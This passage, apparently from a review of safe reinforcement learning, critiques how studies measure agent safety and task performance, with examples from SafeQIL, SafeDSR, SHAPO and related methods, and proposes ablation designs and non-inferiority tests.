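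| Time to complete the task, counting unfinished attempts at the maximum length | The policy finishes only the easy attempts, or takes far too long |
| Spread between training runs, and the worst runs and episodes | A good average hides rare disasters |

If a policy completes $n$ independent test episodes without a violation, its true probability of a violation per episode could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that a policy commits violations in fewer than 1% of episodes therefore takes about 300 violation-free episodes, and showing fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. These episodes test only one trained policy. Training again with a different random seed may produce a much less safe one, so researchers also need to test policies from several training runs.

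### Agents that become safer by giving up the task

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) trained agents on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task. The agents received the task reward but no information about costs. Their method, SafeQIL, estimates the probability $\phi$ that a state resembles the demonstrated ones. As $\phi$ falls, a penalty of $\log \phi$ increasingly replaces the task reward. The penalty is about −0.7 at $\phi = 0.5$ and −4.6 at $\phi = 0.01$. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from giving an unfamiliar state a higher value than a similar demonstrated one.

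The table shows three of the tasks, with the reward and then the cost in each cell. The learned agents' results are averages over three training runs with 40 test episodes each. SAC does not account for safety, and VICRL is an older method that infers constraints from demonstrations.

| Agent | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 27.5 / 49 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
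| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

VICRL has the lowest cost of any learned agent in the table on both car tasks. On CarButton1, its cost is 88% below SAC's, but its reward is so negative that the car must have moved away from its buttons more than towards them. SafeQIL also has negative rewards on these two tasks, though much less so. On PointGoal1, it reduced the cost by 30% and the reward by 81%.

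The human results suggest that safety does not require giving up this much reward. On PointGoal1, the demonstrator had no violations and earned twice as much reward as SafeQIL. On CarPush2, the demonstrator earned five times as much as SAC, so an unconstrained agent's reward is not an upper limit on what a safe agent can earn. The demonstrator may have discarded unsafe attempts, but the remaining ones show that the task can be done safely.

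Papadopoulos and Vouros rank methods by the percentage fall in cost divided by the percentage fall in reward, both relative to SAC. A robot that never moved would earn no reward and, if nothing ran into it, have no cost, so both would fall by 100% and its ratio would be 1. SafeQIL's ratios on the three tasks above are 0.38, 0.64 and 0.54, so a motionless robot would rank above it on all three. On the fourth task, PointCircle2, SafeQIL's ratio is 1.71. Requiring a minimum reward would stop inactive agents from ranking so highly.

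The same problem appears when researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Papadopoulos and Vouros removed six parts of SafeQIL, one at a time, on PointGoal1. Five of the six reduced versions had a lower cost than the full method, but all six earned less reward. Without the part that trains on the demonstrations directly, cost fell from 34 to 8 and reward from 5.3 to −3.7.

Three training runs are also too few for results this variable. On CarButton1, SafeQIL's average cost of 70 has a standard deviation of 73 between runs. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average extends from below zero to about 250. This experiment therefore can't show whether SafeQIL or VICRL is safer on that task.

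### Counting goals reached safely

An agent has to do the task and stay safe in the same episode. Girstl and colleagues measure this with the safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without exceeding its budget:

$$N_{\text{safe}} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\text{goal reached in episode } i \text{ and } C_i \le d\big]$$

where $C_i$ is the total cost of episode $i$ and $d$ is the budget, 5 in their mazes. The table gives averages over ten runs of 500,000 steps in the two-room maze.

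| Method | Goals reached | Goals reached within budget | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 20 | 0.3 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 8,856 | 5 | 0.5 | 35.4 |
| SafeDQN | 1,756 | 469 | −4.9 | 9.0 |
| SafeDSR | 3,534 | 2,147 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The safe goal count reveals failures in both TRPO and PPO. TRPO has a perfect final cost, but its reward of −10 is what an agent gets for spending all 1,000 steps without reaching the goal. PPO reaches the goal thousands of times, but almost always crosses too many marked cells on the way.

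SafeDSR, the method that Girstl and colleagues propose, learns separately where the agent's actions will take it and how much reward and cost it will find there. If the marked cells move, SafeDSR can relearn the costs without relearning how to get around the maze. SafeDQN, their simpler comparison, learns all of this in one value estimate. The safe goal count suits tests with changing hazards because a safe arrival counts as one even if a new layout lengthens the safe route and so lowers the reward.

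The number of times an agent reaches the goal within budget does not show how often it behaves unsafely. In the one-room maze, SafeDQN reached the goal within budget 8,139 times and TRPO with a PID multiplier 6,035 times. But SafeDQN also reached the goal over budget 7,794 times, compared with 834 for TRPO. A designer who cares about safety during training would probably prefer TRPO, even though it reached the goal within budget less often.

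Speed also affects the count, because an agent that finishes sooner can make more attempts in the same number of steps. Each step in the maze reduces the reward by 0.01, so the final rewards of typical runs in the two-room maze correspond to about 30 steps for PPO and 80 for SafeDSR. SafeDSR takes some of the extra steps to avoid marked cells and others because a quarter of its actions are random. Reporting the share of attempts that succeed safely, the time they take and the number of violations would separate these effects.

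Girstl and colleagues summarise most of their results with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This reduces the influence of outliers, which may be the most important runs in safety research. In the three-room maze, SafeDSR's final cost has an interquartile mean of 5.8 and an ordinary mean of 26.0. A single run with a final cost of about 200 would explain the gap.

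### Trade-off curves and rare disasters

When one method gets a higher return and another is safer, a single result for each can't show which is better. Suppose method A gets a return of 20 at a safety cost of 10, and method B gets 15 at a cost of 5. If a higher penalty lets A get 17 at a cost of 5, B has no advantage at that level of safety. Researchers can check this by running each method with several penalties and plotting return against cost. The best combinations form a return-cost frontier, and a better method moves it towards higher return and lower cost.

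Mani and colleagues used such plots to test SHAPO, which calculates each policy update from a slightly worse version of the current policy. The effect is easiest to see for a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Normally, an action at distance $x$ from the average action influences the update in proportion to $x$. With SHAPO, $x$ becomes

$$(x \mp \rho)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{x^2 - (x \mp \rho)^2}{2}\right)$$

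with a minus sign for actions that turned out worse than expected and a plus sign for those that turned out better. Here $\rho$ is the distance to the worse policy. With $\rho = 0.1$, a bad action three standard deviations from the average has 30% more influence than usual, and an equally rare good action has 24% less. At one standard deviation, the change is only about 1%. The agent therefore reacts more strongly to rare mistakes, which should reduce the number of very costly episodes.

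Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing algorithms and ran each version five times. They measured cost per step over 10 million training steps in Safety Gym and total falls over 5 million steps in walking tasks, so short episodes could not hide frequent violations. For the PID Lagrangian method, they also varied the initial multiplier. SHAPO gave a better trade-off between return and cost at every value they tested, so a higher penalty alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

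The SHAPO experiments kept the original algorithms' settings fixed and tuned two additional settings for SHAPO. This isolates what SHAPO adds, but it also gives the SHAPO versions more chances to do well by luck. Choosing those settings on one set of runs and reporting results from another would remove this advantage.

Mani and colleagues studied rare disasters by comparing the 95th percentile of cost per episode on Ant and the 80th on Walker2d. Percentiles are useful when costs build up over an episode, but here a fall ends the episode, so each episode costs either 0 or 1. The failure probability is a clearer measure of falls, because the 95th percentile switches from 1 to 0 as soon as falls drop below 5% of episodes. It would register an improvement from 6% to 4% as a change from 1 to 0, but would not change if falls dropped from 50% to 10%. Mani and colleagues used the 80th percentile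 on Walker2d because the 95th stayed close to 1, but choosing a percentile after seeing the results makes an improvement easier to find.

SHAPO was also tested on tasks with no cost signal. On Ant and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, it reduced early terminations and sped up learning. It helped little on HalfCheetah, which has no such rule. This fits the explanation that SHAPO makes the agent give more weight to rare bad outcomes, including those that only cut off future reward.

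### Separating the effects of the penalty and the termination

Researchers need to train four versions of the same agent to find out whether a penalty and a termination rule work better together. The table gives invented results for two tasks. Each number is the share of test episodes that contain a violation when termination is switched off.

| Version | Task with positive rewards | Task with a steady loss per step |
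|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Penalty only | 15% | 15% |
| Termination only | 10% | 90% |
| Both | 8% | 5% |

In the first task, termination produces most of the improvement and the penalty adds little. In the second, termination alone teaches the agent to cause violations because ending the episode stops its losses, but combining termination with the penalty gives the safest version. A study that compared only using neither method with using both would report a large improvement in each task without showing what caused it.

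Mani and colleagues used this design to separate the effects of their method's changes to the policy update and the value estimate. Changing the value estimate alone could increase the cost. Changing the policy update greatly reduced the cost, and combining the two changes gave the best results for both safety and reward. Hamilton and colleagues used the same design in their docking experiment, with a safety filter in place of termination, and tested every agent with the filter switched off.

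A fair comparison also needs several penalty sizes. A robot that spends 20 steps in a hazard pays the penalty 20 times if the episode continues, but only once if it ends. The same number can therefore be far too large in one version and too small in the other. The versions also need:

- the same number of environment steps, because 1,000 episodes of 50 steps contain only a twentieth as much experience as 1,000 full episodes;
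- the same inputs, including the remaining budget if the termination rule depends on it;
- the same number of attempts at tuning, on different runs from those in the final comparison;
- the same treatment of time limits, as truncations.

Testing five penalty sizes, including zero, both with and without termination requires 100 runs at ten runs per setting. Mani and colleagues report that training for 10 million steps on PointGoal1 took about 85 minutes on ten processor cores. At that speed, the 100 runs would take about six days on one such machine, not counting tuning and testing.

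### How to test for "no loss"

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that performance stayed the same. Suppose the original agent averages a return of 100 and the safer one 96, over five runs each, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −18.6 to +10.6. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a loss of 18.

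Medical researchers face the same problem when showing that a gentler treatment works about as well as the standard one, and they use a non-inferiority test. Before the experiment, they choose the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. They conclude that the new treatment is good enough only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. The table applies this test to an agent that may lose at most 5 points of return.

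| 95% interval for the change in return | Significant difference? | Loss within the accepted limit? |
|---|---|---|
| −18.6 to +10.6 | No | Not shown |
| −4 to +3 | No | Yes |
| −3.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| −12 to −6 | Yes | No |

In the third row, the safer agent definitely loses some return, but the loss is small enough to accept. This is often the best result a safety method can achieve, because avoiding hazards usually takes time.

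Such a test needs more runs than most studies in this field use. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, the accepted loss is $\delta$ and the two agents really perform equally well, each needs roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs for an 80% chance of passing. With $\sigma = 10$, that is about 63 runs for an accepted loss of 5 and 16 runs for an accepted loss of 10.

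The accepted loss should depend on how people will use the agent, for example on how many fewer deliveries per day they would tolerate. It also has to be small compared with what the original agent achieves. SAC scored only 1.5 on CarPush2, so with an accepted loss of 2, a robot that never moved would pass.

Safety needs a separate test, in which the whole confidence interval for the change in failure probability must lie below zero. An agent must pass both tests to support the claim that safety improved without an unacceptable loss of task performance. Requiring both passes keeps the chance of wrongly accepting the claim no higher than the error rate allowed for a single test, so researchers don't have to make either test stricter.

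### Which published comparisons meet these conditions

The table covers the main experiments and compares the three methods above with three earlier ones: Sun and colleagues' early-terminated MDP, Nangue Tasse and colleagues' estimated Minmax penalty, and Chane-Sane and colleagues' graded termination (CaT).

| Method | Main measure of safety | Runs per method | Tested with and without termination? | Tested with several penalties? |
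|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-terminated MDP | Cost per episode, success without touching lava | 10 in the mazes | In walking tasks | Yes, with termination on |
| Minmax penalty | Failure rate and total failures | 10 | Not in the main test | In a small grid |
| CaT | Share of time over the torque limit | 4 | No, only graded and full termination | No |
| SHAPO | Cost per step, total falls, costly episodes | 5 | No | Several initial multipliers |
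| SafeQIL | Cost per episode | 3 | No | No |
| SafeDSR | Goals reached within budget, final cost | 10 | No | No |

Sun and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the penalty from that of termination. Besides their walking tests, they varied the termination reward in three navigation tasks. Lower values gave slightly lower costs and slightly lower returns, so the penalty had some effect beyond that of ending the episode. But they did not test the same penalties without termination.

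Nangue Tasse and colleagues guard best against mistaking shorter episodes for safer behavior. They applied the same termination rule to every method in their main test and reported episode length alongside failures and return.

CaT's results support a claim of no loss in task performance, but only relative to N-P3O, another constrained method. CaT's average total reward was about 90 higher. If the reported spreads are standard deviations between runs, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 168, which excludes a loss. Testing whether the constraints reduced performance at all would require a comparison with a robot trained without them.

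None of the six papers sets a limit on performance loss in advance and tests against it, and none trains all four combinations of penalty and termination. OmniSafe's benchmark has three of the four, if PPO with a Lagrange multiplier counts as the penalty-only version. Completing it would take one more set of training runs, with both the multiplier and early termination, and retesting the policies trained with early termination over full episodes.
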